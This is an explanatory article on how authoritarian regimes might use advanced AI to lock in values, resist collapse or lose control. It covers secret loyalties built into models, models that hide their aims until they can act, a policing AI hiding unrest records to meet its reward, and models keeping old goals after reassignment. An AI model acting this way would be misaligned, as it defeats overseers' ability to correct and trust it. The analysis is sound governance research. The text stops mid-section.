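# Advanced AI under authoritarian governments: value lock-in, misaligned deployment and the distribution of capability

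## What does it mean for an authoritarian state to control advanced AI?

The study of advanced AI under authoritarian governments is part of AI governance, the field concerned with how states, companies and international bodies steer the development and use of artificial intelligence (AI). The central question is what may happen if a government that its people cannot vote out, and that no court can overrule, comes to control advanced AI. Advanced AI here means systems that match or exceed skilled people at most intellectual work, including most of the intellectual work for which states now need people, and that can act on their own for long periods. Such a government might make its values permanent, hand authority to AI systems that do not do what it intends, or gain power at the expense of other states and its own people. China is the main case because it is the only authoritarian state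 with laboratories near the frontier of the technology, but most of the arguments would apply to any unchecked government, including one that began as a democracy.

### Authoritarian states, regimes and populations

An authoritarian state is one whose people cannot remove their rulers through free elections and whose courts, press and parliament are too weak or too dependent to constrain them. Both conditions come in degrees. One of the leading measures comes from V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy), a University of Gothenburg project that collects the judgments of more than 4,000 scholars and country experts. *Regimes of the World* (Lührmann, Tannenberg and Lindberg, 2018) used V-Dem's data to sort countries into four classes, and *The "Regimes of the World" data* (Herre, 2021) describes them in plain terms. A closed autocracy lacks multi-party elections for the chief executive, the legislature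 or both. An electoral autocracy holds such elections, but without the freedoms of speech and association that would make them free and fair. An electoral democracy has free and fair elections. A liberal democracy also has individual and minority rights, equality before the law, and courts and a legislature that constrain the executive.

In *Democracy Report 2026*, Nord, Altman and colleagues (2026) count 92 autocracies and 87 democracies at the end of 2025, with 74% of the world's people living in the autocracies. They class China, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Qatar as closed autocracies and Russia as an electoral one. Twenty-one countries are so close to the line between autocracy and democracy that measurement error could put them on either side. Herre gives the example of Zambia, which became an "electoral democracy" in 2005 though its score had barely changed. Lührmann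 and colleagues apply a stricter standard than other datasets and classify 7% to 12% of cases differently.

The worry about advanced AI applies less to some states classed as authoritarian. Nord and colleagues list both India and Russia as electoral autocracies, but India's governing party can still lose an election, so it is unlikely to rule permanently. The label arguably matters less than whether anyone can remove the rulers, and whether anyone in the country can refuse or overrule an order about how an AI system is trained or used.

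Statements such as "China would lock in its values" also fail to distinguish between the state, the regime and the population. Magyar and Madlovics, in *Regime, State, Violence, and Coercion*, follow Max Weber in defining the state as the institution through which a ruling elite exercises the monopoly of legitimate violence in a territory. A regime is the set of formal and informal rules about who rules and how. Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014), in *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions*, define it as the rules that determine which interests the leadership group represents and whether those interests can restrain the dictator. Iran had one autocratic regime under the Pahlavi shahs and, from 1979, a second under the clergy, with a new elite and very different policies. That second regime continued when Ali Khamenei succeeded Ruhollah Khomeini as leader. Regime durability, which is how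 long a regime can be expected to last given its yearly chance of falling, therefore differs from how long a leader stays in office and how long a country remains continuously autocratic.

AI might help to preserve the values of the leadership group, which the population may not share. In China, the "white paper" protests of 2022 grew out of anger at pandemic lockdowns and included direct criticism of the central leadership despite heavy censorship (Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues, 2026, *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence*).

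### Models, weights and compute

The AI systems at issue are general-purpose models, which learn from very large amounts of text, images and other data and can then do many kinds of task. A model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers that set how strongly each unit in an artificial neural network acts on the next. During training, the model processes an enormous number of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the model errs. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a first stage, pre-training, that takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, followed by post-training, which uses further examples and rewards to shape behaviour. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the report. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time,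 so it stops being one when enough better models appear.

Inference means running a trained model to do work. A single answer takes very little computing compared with a training run, but a state that wanted millions of copies working in its ministries and armed forces would need a great many chips for inference too. Compute usually means the chips and machine time used for both training and inference. Unlike a model's weights, which are a file that anyone who has it can copy, compute is physical equipment that someone has to buy, house and power. Advanced deployment means running advanced AI at a scale and in roles that change what a state can do, which goes far beyond a ministry subscribing to a chatbot.

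An AI system is aligned to the extent that it uses its capabilities in line with someone's intentions or values. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* leaves open whether that means the developer, the user, a community or society. A surveillance system that does what a dictator wants is aligned with the dictator, however much it harms everyone else. A misaligned system pursues aims that its developers or operators did not intend. Developers cannot write the right aims directly into a model, because its behaviour comes from training rather than hand-written instructions. For instance, a model may learn a goal that fits all its training examples but differs from the intended goal in situations the examples did not cover.

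### Four degrees of control

"Control" of a frontier model can mean several things, and they give a state very different powers.

The weakest form of control is access through someone else's service. Officials send requests to a model on a foreign company's computers, and the company can log the requests, refuse some of them, alter the model overnight or close the account. Some companies let customers fine-tune a model, or train it a little further on their own examples, but the company keeps the weights. Service access can still let a state copy some of the model's abilities through distillation, which means training another model on its outputs. This can work even when the original model's weights are secret.

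A state that holds a copy of a model's weights can use the model without anyone's permission. It may have downloaded an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the weights, or stolen a closed one. With enough chips, it can run the model unobserved, retrain it for new purposes and remove the safeguards that made the original refuse harmful requests. The developer can neither recall the copy nor force a correction onto it. Bengio and colleagues regard stolen weights as more dangerous in one respect, because closed models are on average more capable than open ones. However, the copy usually comes without the training data and code, and always without the staff who made the model, and it stays as it was when acquired unless someone does the work of improving it.

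A state that can direct a domestic developer has the use of its engineers as well as its model weights. It can decide what goes into the training data, which requests the model refuses, which users the company reports to the police and which ministry gets the chips first. A company protected by independent courts may refuse such orders and sue. Under an authoritarian government, refusal is dangerous, and the company may be private only in name. Magyar and Madlovics observe that the line between state and regime blurs where political power has merged with business and communal life. Even so, officials may not understand what the engineers have built. They may have to rely on the engineers to tell them what a model will do, and the engineers have reason to report what their superiors would like to hear.

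A state has the fullest control over advanced AI when it can train successor models itself, because it can then get a more capable model without waiting for someone else to build one. Each new generation requires data, specialist labour and compute on the scale of pre-training. A state that relies on distillation may stay close behind the leader but cannot overtake it by that means, because a student model needs a stronger teacher that already exists.

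These degrees of control are not strictly ranked. A state may direct a domestic developer whose best model is worse than one it could rent abroad. A copy of an adequate model may be enough for repression at home. But a regime needs to train successor models if it wants to decide from the start what values its most capable systems hold and to keep pace as its rivals' systems improve.

### Three worries

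Value lock-in occurs when the values guiding the most powerful actors become very unlikely to change for a very long time. Dictatorships have so far had to work through people. Soldiers can refuse to fire, officials can drift from their predecessors' doctrine, and leaders die and are succeeded by people with other ideas. AI systems that held a regime's values, and that the regime could copy exactly and restore at will, might take over those roles and remove those sources of change. It is an open question whether any regime could keep this up for centuries, which would require preventing value drift, the gradual and unintended change in the values that a person, institution or AI system acts on. Even a doctrine that most people now accept could do great damage if nobody could ever correct it.

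A regime might also deploy AI systems that do not do what it intends. For example, a policing system that a ministry rewards for low recorded unrest may learn to suppress the records. Human bureaucracies make similar mistakes, but the mistakes become more serious as an AI system gains authority over weapons, infrastructure or the development of further AI. In the extreme case, known as loss of control, AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. Control could also slip away gradually, as officials come to rely on AI for decisions until they no longer exercise any real choice. A powerful system that escaped its operators would not necessarily stay within their borders, so other countries have a stake in how carefully an authoritarian state deploys AI.

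The worry about the distribution of capability is that AI could increase a regime's power over people abroad and at home. A regime with much better AI than its rivals might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all of them. Inside a country, AI can shift power away from the soldiers, officials and workers whose cooperation rulers have always needed. The extreme form is singular loyalty, in which AI systems obey one leader or small group rather than laws or institutions. Both shifts could happen without permanent value lock-in or AI systems escaping control. The foreign and domestic dangers need separate arguments, because "authoritarian" describes how rulers treat their own country. The people most exposed to AI-assisted repression in China, for example, are Chinese, and a regime's close surveillance of its own people does not by itself make it a threat to its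 neighbours.

### Why lock-in presupposes alignment

A regime can use an AI system to lock in its values only if the system holds those values and keeps holding them when nobody is checking, so the regime must first solve the alignment problem for its own purposes. If it fails and deploys the system anyway, any aims that persist will be the system's, and the rulers may be among the first to lose power. To some extent, therefore, losing control of the system rules out locking in the regime's values.

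Let *d* be the chance that a regime gives AI systems enough authority to settle the country's future, and *a* the chance that those systems, once in place, hold the values the regime prescribed. The chance that this leads to lock-in of the regime's values is at most *d* × *a*, and the chance that it leads to a takeover by misaligned systems is at most *d* × (1 − *a*). For illustration, if *d* is 0.5 and *a* is 0.8, these limits are 0.40 and 0.10. If alignment is harder and *a* is only 0.2, they are 0.10 and 0.40. For a given *d*, better alignment methods shift probability from takeover to lock-in, which is also a bad outcome, and the sum of the limits doesn't change. Better methods may also raise *d*, because a regime that trusts its systems more will probably give them more authority.

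The two outcomes are not entirely separate. A regime can be wrong about *a*, because systems that obey in every test may later act on other aims. An attempt at lock-in could then turn into a loss of control years after it seemed to have succeeded. A country will also run many systems, some aligned with the regime's aims and some not. Cameras, censorship filters and face recognition do not require a deep solution to alignment, and they might keep a regime in power longer without locking in its values permanently.

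Efforts to change the distribution of capability face the same conflict. Keeping frontier models away from authoritarian states makes it harder for them to lock in their values, but it concentrates the technology in fewer hands elsewhere. Spreading the technology makes it less likely that any one party will dominate, but it also increases the number of governments that might deploy a system they cannot control. Published alignment methods may help authoritarian governments as well as democratic ones.

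### Where the concern came from, and which states it is about

The idea of permanence came from philosophers who study humanity's long-run prospects. Nick Bostrom introduced the term "singleton" for a world order with a single decision-maker at the highest level. In 2020, Toby Ord listed an "enforced dystopia", a world that a small group wants and imposes on everyone else, as a possible existential catastrophe. William MacAskill wrote about value lock-in in 2022. Research on digital repression supplied the present-day cases. The main one is Xinjiang in western China, where the authorities monitor the Uyghur population by combining biometric data, phone tracking and AI-driven risk scores.

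"AI-enabled authoritarianism terrifies me," Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI developer Anthropic, wrote in a January 2026 essay. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes this line along with his judgment that China is second only to the United States in AI capability and is the country most likely to overtake it. Anthropic competes with Chinese laboratories, which is a reason for some caution about his framing, but in the same essay he names AI companies as the next tier of risk after authoritarian governments.

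China comes first because it is a closed autocracy with domestic developers near the frontier, and so arguably has every degree of control. Russia has an autocratic government and large security services but no developer near the frontier, so the relevant questions concern its access to AI through foreign services, downloaded weights and theft. The Gulf monarchies approach AI through compute, buying chips and building data centres that would let them run models others have trained.

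Some democracies may also become autocracies. Nord and colleagues count 44 countries that were moving towards autocracy in 2025, including the United States. They reclassified it that year from a liberal to an electoral democracy, and found that their measure of legislative constraints on the executive had fallen by a third in twelve months while elections remained largely unaffected. Carrozza and colleagues argue that AI may help governments in the middle of such a change more than it helps established autocracies. China built its apparatus of control over decades, on top of neighbourhood committees and local police stations, whereas an aspiring autocrat can now buy parts of one ready-made. Amodei calls for democracies to use AI only in ways that do not make them more like their autocratic adversaries, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from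 their own AI*. If a country that already had frontier developers lost its checks on the executive, its rulers would not need to steal or copy a model.

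## Why do authoritarian regimes fall, and which of those causes could AI remove?

According to Svolik (2012), roughly two thirds of the dictators who served between 1946 and 2008 lost office by unconstitutional means, and regime insiders overthrew more than two thirds of those. AI could remove some causes of collapse, chiefly by replacing people who can now refuse a ruler's orders, but it is much less clear that it could protect a ruler from the small circle that runs the AI.

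### How regimes have ended

Authoritarian regimes often survive the fall of their ruler. Geddes and colleagues recorded when 280 autocratic regimes began and ended between 1946 and 2010, and found that only about 45% of leadership changes also ended the regime. More than half of the regimes that fell were replaced by another autocracy, so fewer than a quarter of leadership changes led to democracy.

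The same data give a rough base rate of about 4.9% a year. Of the 280 regimes, 54 were still in power in 2010, so 226 had ended over 4,587 country-years (a country-year is one country observed for one year). At a steady 4.9%, half of all regimes would fall within 14 years, which matches the median duration that Geddes and colleagues report. Military regimes fell much more often than average, at about 13% a year, and monarchies much less often, at about 2%.

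The rate also depends on what counts as a new regime. Djuve, Knutsen and Wig (2018), in *Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution*, set a lower threshold and counted 925 regimes where Geddes and colleagues counted 487, autocratic and democratic together. Across more than 1,900 regimes since 1789, they found that the most common endings were coups and changes that the rulers guided themselves, such as turning a monarchy into a republic. They found that collapses come in waves. Between 1880 and the First World War, 1% to 5% of regimes broke down in a given year, but about 20% did so in 1848.

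Coups have become rarer since the Cold War. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz report in *The Rising Threat of Revolt in Autocracies* that military coups caused almost half of autocrats' exits in the 1960s and 1970s but less than 10% in the decade to 2012, while the share who left amid revolt rose from 4% to 12%. Most of the others left through civil war, elections, term limits or death in office. If that pattern has held, tools that prevent mass protest would be more useful to a ruler now than they were fifty years ago. The pattern may not last, since revolts were also common around 1848 and in the 1920s, then became rarer.

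In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman give four reasons why governments have been unstable: foreign intervention, ageing and death, technological or social change, and internal rebellion. They argue that artificial general intelligence (AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any person) could remove all four. They claim that this is feasible but say little about how likely it is.

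### Foreign armies and foreign examples

Foreign armies ended Hitler's regime after twelve years, and they also ended Mussolini's and the Khmer Rouge's. To remove this cause, AI would have to give a regime either defences strong enough to deter every rival or a lead large enough to dominate them all. Finnveden and colleagues have something like the second in mind. They expect foreign intervention to stop mattering only if the world becomes highly unified, for example under a world government, which is a very demanding condition.

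Nuclear weapons may already have removed much of the risk of invasion for some regimes. The economist Bryan Caplan argued on Econlib (2009) that Soviet communism could have lasted forever with strict internal security and a nuclear arsenal. If he is right about deterrence, invasion accounts for only a small part of the yearly risk that the regimes in China and Russia will fall. AI could then do little to reduce the risk of invasion further, unless a rival's AI made their nuclear deterrents less reliable.

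Other countries can also weaken a regime by example. In *The totalitarian threat* (2008), Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith in their own system because people in freer societies were obviously richer and happier. In extracts from his draft that he posted on Econlib (2005), he described a "totalitarian dilemma" in which a totalitarian state that coexists with freer ones must either expose its future leaders to demoralising influences or shut out ideas it needs and fall dangerously far behind.

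AI might ease this dilemma. If AI systems did the research and read the foreign journals, a regime could send fewer of its future leaders abroad. It would still have to stop its officials from noticing that life was better elsewhere, and isolation can leave a country vulnerable to foreign powers. Japan almost completely suppressed guns while it was cut off from the world, then rearmed after an American fleet arrived in 1853. Only a world with no freer countries would remove the comparison, which is why Caplan regards movement towards world government as the great political danger.

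### Death and succession

Caplan sees the main technological danger as anything that helps authoritarian regimes solve the problem of succession. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and Deng Xiaoping moved China towards a market economy after Mao died. Mikhail Gorbachev inherited a stable dictatorship, tried to reform it and brought it down. In each case, the new leaders had different ideas from their predecessors and enough power to act on them.

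Finnveden and colleagues contrast this with Anders Sandberg's estimate that ending ageing would keep the average dictator in power for only four more years. Both findings can be true. Most dictators lose office well before old age, so a cure for ageing would add little to the average. However, age eventually removes the few who survive every plot and revolt, as it did Stalin and Mao. Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2018) also found in *Why Dictatorships Fall* that a regime is especially likely to enter a crisis after the death of a dictator who had concentrated great power in his own hands.

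To prevent a ruler's death from bringing down the regime, AI would have to extend the ruler's life by speeding up medical research, or keep pursuing the ruler's aims after death. The second option raises the question of whether any system could hold those aims steady for centuries. Monarchies already have a more conventional remedy, a rule that settles in advance who will succeed the ruler. This may be part of the reason for their low failure rate, although Geddes and colleagues had only 19 monarchies to study.

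### Technological and social change

New technology can change which values help a group prosper and how quickly ideas spread. Agriculture probably made societies more accepting of hierarchy, and the printing press helped spread Protestantism. Finnveden and colleagues expect such changes to stop once people have invented all the major technologies. These changes could stop mattering earlier if one coalition became so dominant that no invention could help a weaker group overtake it.

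Until then, AI would probably make this source of instability worse. According to the same paper, AI could speed up both technological progress and the social processes that lead to wars and shifts of power, so people might live through a great deal of turmoil in a single year. A regime would have to survive that period before it could become permanent.

Djuve and colleagues found that low incomes and slow or negative growth predict regime breakdown, and that low incomes are strongly related to popular uprisings in particular. A regime that used AI to make its people richer might therefore last longer, even without new weapons or cameras. But this correlation comes from economies in which growth usually created jobs. If the gains went to data centre owners while many people lost their jobs, growth might protect the regime much less.

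### Rebellion and the need for obedient people

A rebellion can succeed because soldiers and police join it or stand aside, or because the rebels are strong enough to beat them. Finnveden and colleagues argue that AI could prevent the first by taking over the work of the regime's human supporters, and the second by making the regime far more powerful than its population.

An authoritarian regime depends on its supporters, and any officer, soldier or clerk may refuse an order, delay it or warn the people at risk. During the Arab Spring of 2011, the armies of Egypt and Tunisia resisted calls for a brutal crackdown, and both presidents fell. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz report that some scholars attribute this restraint to the armies' relative professionalism. Syria's largely clan-based and highly loyal security services fought for the regime, which survived until rebels took Damascus in December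 2024.

Rulers can buy loyalty or choose loyal people, but they have to keep doing so. An AI system that developers had successfully trained to obey one person would have no relatives among the protesters and no career to protect if the regime fell. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe three risk factors that follow from this. They are writing about AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons design, strategy and hacking, together with robots that can replace soldiers.

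One risk factor is singular loyalty, where AI systems obey a single leader even when the orders are illegal. Davidson and colleagues do not think this would happen by default, because many people will want military and government systems to follow the law, but they give an example of how it could happen anyway. A country facing a dangerous rival buys robot soldiers in a hurry, and the developers train them to obey both the law and the head of state without settling which comes first. In some situations, the robots will then carry out illegal orders that human soldiers might have refused. An authoritarian ruler would meet less resistance, since no independent court or parliament would insist that the law come first.

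Secret loyalty, in which an AI system appears to serve an institution while working for someone else, is harder to notice. The head of an AI company could order the AI systems that do its research to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation of models. Those models would build it into their successors, until a compromised model controlled weapons. Researchers have already trained models that hide their aims until they can act on them, but in April 2025 Davidson and colleagues considered the deception in such models basic and easy to discover.

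The remaining risk factor is exclusive access to very capable AI. If everyone had the same systems, different groups could keep each other in check. But rising costs and government centralisation could leave only one or two leading projects, and a few people at the top of a project might reserve its best models for themselves. They could then use those models to plan a takeover, design weapons without a large staff who might leak the plans, or hack into military systems that others control.

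According to The Decoder's summary, Amodei's January 2026 essay "The Adolescence of Technology" lists several tools that autocracies could use for repression: swarms of fully autonomous weapons, mass surveillance by AI, propaganda tailored to each person over years, and AI advisers on strategy. Each could take over work that now requires many people. Swarms could replace soldiers, surveillance systems could replace informers and the police who read their reports, personalised propaganda could do the work of party organisers, and AI advisers could do the work of generals and ministers. Amodei's main worry about autonomous weapons and strategic decision-making by AI is that there would be too few "fingers on the button", which would also mean fewer people able to refuse an order.

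These tools require different levels of technology. A state can automate much of its surveillance while its army remains entirely human. That would help it find the organisers of a protest, but it would still need soldiers willing to fire if the protest went ahead.

### The people a ruler would still need

A ruler who replaced an army with AI would still depend on people, though on far fewer of them. The ruler would need engineers to train the models, operators to run the data centres, suppliers to provide the chips, and somebody to hold the credentials for changing a system's orders. These people would be too few to overwhelm the regime, but each would have much more leverage than an ordinary soldier. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz note that a coup requires only a handful of people, whereas a revolt requires tens of thousands. According to Davidson and colleagues, a few battalions have been enough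 for a coup when they could stop other forces from intervening.

AI could also give insiders new ways to seize power. Two of the three risk factors, secret loyalty and exclusive access, threaten a sitting dictator as well as a democracy. A developer could build a hidden loyalty into the ruler's weapons, and a rival with better hacking tools could take control of them. The ruler could hire auditors to check the systems, but the auditors would need to be about as skilled as the developers, and the ruler would have to trust the auditors.

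Davidson and colleagues recommend that governments buy military AI from several independent providers and that no one person should direct enough of it to stage a coup. A dictator who wants the systems to be loyal to one person would have to do nearly the opposite. Putting every system under one chain of command would make that chain a very attractive target, because whoever captured it would control the whole state. If the ruler instead divided the systems among the army, the police and the party, each would have its own force, and the ruler would again have to manage rivals.

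An AI system that obeys only the ruler also makes succession harder in one respect, because it must be told whom to obey after he dies. If he names an heir, the heir has a reason to hasten the ruler's death, and ambitious officials know whom to gather around. If he names a committee, its members may fight over who speaks for it.

Davidson and colleagues suggest that once AI systems could do AI research, a ruler could replace even the engineers and his closest allies, and would then need almost nobody. He would depend instead on the systems obeying him, which is an alignment problem. But first he would have to get through a period when generals and officials could see that they were about to become unnecessary and still had the means to act. This might be the most dangerous time of his rule, unless it passed very quickly or he could hide what was happening.

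AI therefore seems more likely to remove the threat of mass refusal and revolt than the threat from insiders, at least until a regime can automate the development and operation of AI. This matters for how long regimes last, because insiders have historically been the greater threat.

### How durability differs from lock-in

A regime can become much more durable and still be far from permanent. If its chance of falling each year is a constant *p*, its chance of surviving *t* years is (1 − *p*)^*t*.

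| Yearly chance of falling | Chance of lasting 100 years | Chance of lasting 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (about the average since 1946) | 0.6% | effectively zero |
| 2% (about the rate for monarchies) | 13% | effectively zero |
| 0.5% | 61% | 0.7% |
| 0.07% | 93% | 50% |

If a regime's risk of falling dropped from 5% a year to 0.5%, its chance of lasting a century would rise from under 1% to about 60%, and a child born under it would probably live their whole life under it. The regime would still almost certainly fall within a thousand years. To have an even chance of lasting that long, it would need to cut the yearly risk another sevenfold, to about 0.07%.

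The formula also shows how much a regime's survival depends on the causes AI doesn't remove. Suppose a 5% yearly risk of falling consists of three percentage points from insiders, one from revolt and one from everything else. AI that prevented every revolt would reduce the yearly risk to 4%, which would raise the chance of lasting a century only from 0.6% to 1.7%. If it also prevented insider coups, the yearly risk would be 1% and the chance of lasting a century would be 37%, but the chance of lasting a thousand years would still be about 0.004%.

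The risk of collapse varies over time, and a bad year such as 1848 can bring down many regimes at once. A regime can also survive while its values change. The Chinese Communist Party has ruled since 1949, but Deng's market reforms went against much of what Mao had stood for. Value lock-in would require the regime, or its successor, to keep both power and the same aims.

For a regime to have a good chance of lasting indefinitely, its yearly risk of falling would have to keep shrinking towards zero. Finnveden and colleagues describe how a dominant government could first make itself secure for a few decades, then use that time to develop the means of lasting for a few centuries, and so on. The risk need not shrink quickly. If it started at 0.5% and each year's risk were 1% smaller than the last (0.5%, then 0.495%, and so on), the regime would have about a 61% chance of never falling.

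Nobody has observed a regime whose risk of collapse fell in this way for centuries, so estimates of the likelihood are largely guesses. Caplan put the chance of a world totalitarian government that lasts a thousand years or more at 5%, though he wrote on Econlib (2008) that he had never lost a night's sleep over it. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* puts the chance of stable totalitarianism below 1%, using what it calls a highly simplified calculation.

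## Could a regime fix its values for centuries or longer?

Finnveden and colleagues argue that advanced AI would make it feasible, though not necessarily likely, for a powerful enough government to fix its values for centuries or longer. Their case that values could be stored is strong, but their case that AI systems could be kept faithful to those values is weaker. The last step of the argument requires a degree of dominance that no government has ever had.

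### From a stored record to a lasting institution

The regime first needs a detailed record of what it values. Past rulers left constitutions, scriptures and testaments, which later generations copied accurately but read in new ways. A digital record could hold much more, and might be an AI system trained on everything a founder wrote and said. Officials a thousand years later could then ask it about cases the founder never considered.

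Digital error correction could protect such a record from physical decay. Suppose each bit (a single 0 or 1) has a 1.5 in 100 billion chance of flipping on a given day, a plausible rate for ordinary computer memory. Without error correction, a bit would have less than a 1% chance of going a billion years without flipping. If the computer instead kept five copies of every bit and reset all five to the majority value each day, a petabyte of data (a million gigabytes) would have about a 99.99% chance of lasting a billion years without an error. Storing the data at several sites would protect it against fires and earthquakes. These calculations assume that someone keeps replacing the hardware and that failures are independent. Data would still be lost if a war destroyed every site or an operator deleted the same file everywhere.

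The regime also needs AI systems that are aligned with the record, which Finnveden and colleagues think enough investment could achieve. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), William MacAskill describes how the arrangement might work for a regime that wanted to make a constitution permanent:

- The regime aligns an AI system whose goal is to enforce the constitution.
- It builds its military and police systems to obey the constitution, to consult the constitutional AI when the meaning is in dispute, and to stop anyone from building systems that are not loyal to it.
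- It stores the constitutional AI's weights in several places.
- As the working systems learn and change, it reloads the original to check that they still hold to their original goals.

MacAskill compares the last step to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to explain the United States Constitution, rather than leaving its interpretation to the Supreme Court.

Finally, the institution has to withstand everyone who might want to overthrow it. Finnveden and colleagues assume here that a large majority of the world's economic and military powers has agreed to set it up and given it the means to defend itself. On that assumption, they think it could pursue its aims for millions of years or more.

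MacAskill is more willing to guess at likelihood. He expects events this century to remove about a third of the variance in how good the long-run future will be, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or an AI takeover. This estimate is his personal judgment and covers much more than authoritarian rule.

### Resets, tests and votes

An AI system that runs a country has to keep learning, and what it learns may change its goals. Finnveden and colleagues propose several safeguards against this value drift. The regime can reset the system to an earlier version, which removes later changes. It can test the system repeatedly on invented situations and compare its decisions with the original's. It can also have many copies consider each important decision and act only on the majority's choice, so that a single drifted copy can do little harm.

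Resets and tests both have limits. If the regime restores a system to its state of fifty years ago, the system will need a briefing on everything that has happened since then to be useful, and whoever writes the briefing can slant it. Tests catch drift only in the kinds of situation they cover, and a system that had drifted would have a reason to hide the change if it could recognise a test.

Voting works very well if the copies drift independently. Suppose a regime runs 11 copies and each has a 10% chance of drifting in a given year. The chance that at least six drift, making a majority, is the sum of C(11, *k*) × 0.1^*k* × 0.9^(11 − *k*) for *k* from 6 to 11, where C(11, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* copies out of 11. This is about 0.03%. The danger is probably even smaller, since copies that drifted for unrelated reasons would often disagree with each other. But if a single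 cause acts on all 11, such as a flaw in their shared training, either all of them drift or none do, and the chance of a bad majority stays at 10%. The vote would be unanimous in both cases, so it would give no warning of the drift.

Most real cases would fall in between. In the table, each copy still has a 10% overall chance of drifting, but some of that risk comes from a cause that affects every copy at once.

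| Yearly chance of a cause that makes every copy drift | Chance that most of 11 copies have drifted | Chance that most of 101 copies have drifted |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.03% | effectively zero |
| 1% | 1.02% | 1.00% |
| 5% | 5.00% | 5.00% |
| 10% | 10% | 10% |

One percentage point of shared risk makes a bad majority more than thirty times as likely, and adding copies barely lowers that probability. The risk also accumulates over time. If the regime reset all 11 copies every year, the probability of at least one bad majority in a century would be about 3% with independent drift alone and 64% with one percentage point of shared risk added.

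*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives a general formula for the variance of the share of voters who are right. If each of *N* voters is right with probability *p*, and the average correlation between any two is *ρ*, the variance is *p*(1 − *p*)/*N* × (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*). As *N* grows, this falls towards *p*(1 − *p*)*ρ* rather than zero, so adding voters eventually stops making the majority more reliable. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) uses a standard model of correlated voters to show that the accuracy of a three-voter majority falls steadily as correlation rises, until the majority is no better than a single voter.

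Research on existing models suggests that the correlation could be high, although it concerns ordinary mistakes rather than drifting values. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested a panel of nine models from seven families on questions about what follows from a short text. The panel was worth only about two independent votes, and its majority vote was 8 to 22 percentage points less accurate than that of nine independent judges would have been. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time on a test of Colombian law, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. The models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that pairs of more accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong, so better models may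 not solve the problem. Copies of one loyal system would have even more in common than the models in these studies.

A regime could make its copies more independent by training them separately on different data, or by keeping some away from current events for decades. But separately trained systems might understand its values differently from the start. The regime would have to tolerate some disagreement among its enforcers for their votes to mean much.

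### Drift through the files

Direct experiments on goal drift cover short simulations, not centuries, but they suggest that copying an AI's weights would not stop its goals from drifting. In *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike and colleagues (2025) found that every AI agent they tested drifted to some degree from its assigned goal over long tasks. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with newer models. Each model managed a simulated fund with orders to maximise profit, while stakeholder messages and news reports pushed it to cut emissions instead. All of them stuck to profit over 30 steps, apart from minor fluctuations.

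The researchers then had the newer models take over a fund from GPT-4o-mini, an older model that had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had resisted the pressure when they started afresh, mostly continued in the older model's direction. Only GPT-5.1 held to its goal consistently in all the variations. Developers have since released much more capable models, so the exact results are dated, but the mechanism matters for lock-in. The new models' weights had not changed, so the drift came only from the record of their predecessor's work. A regime that replaced a corrupted system with a perfect copy of the original, but gave the copy its predecessor's files, might bring the drift back.

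Some models instead failed to change goals when ordered to. Menon and colleagues changed a model's orders after 15 steps from maximising profit to minimising emissions, but Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. That kind of stability might be a problem for a ruler who changed his mind. The researchers also found that how well a model obeyed when two instructions directly conflicted was a poor guide to whether it would drift, which suggests that a regime would need to test for each separately.

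### Permanent loyalty and binding commitments

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue that a regime could get permanent loyalty much more easily from AI supporters than from human ones. It could save a snapshot of a perfectly loyal model and keep replacing its AI workforce with fresh copies. They point out that religions and political institutions have lasted for centuries partly because people could copy their key texts unchanged, and they think AI could let people copy an entire regime in a similar way.

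The history of such texts also shows why a perfect copy may not be enough. The United States Supreme Court read the same constitutional guarantee of equal protection as permitting racial segregation in 1896 and as forbidding it in public schools in 1954. A stored AI system would improve on a stored text by preserving a reader along with the words, but that reader would still have to apply the words to a world its makers had not seen.

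A regime might engineer loyalty in its people as well as its machines. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that advances in neuroscience and psychology could let people shape their own preferences and those of their children. MacAskill suggests that the subjects of a future dictatorship would probably support it sincerely, because somebody would have designed them to. Such a regime could be certain that its citizens would never rebel, so it would not need to watch them. Designing citizens this way would require far more advanced technology than building a loyal army of robots.

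AI might also let states make commitments that nobody could later break. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a treaty under which two countries either restrict their automated militaries to make them unable to violate its terms, or hand enforcement to "treaty bots" run by a third party. The treaty could continue even if both countries came to regret it. A single state could also bind itself, for instance to retaliate against any attack with weapons of mass destruction even when retaliation would harm it too.

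An authoritarian ruler could use such commitments to bind his successors, and rival regimes could use them to guarantee each other's survival without any of them having to dominate the rest. But the parties to a treaty would have to verify that all of each other's military and police systems complied. MacAskill thinks this would be possible in principle if researchers learned to read an AI system's aims from its weights. A secretive government might find such verification very hard to accept, because inspectors who could confirm that its military systems complied could also find out whom those systems obeyed.

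### A doctrine, a party or a person

An authoritarian regime might want to lock in a doctrine, a party's hold on power or one person's wishes, and these could conflict.

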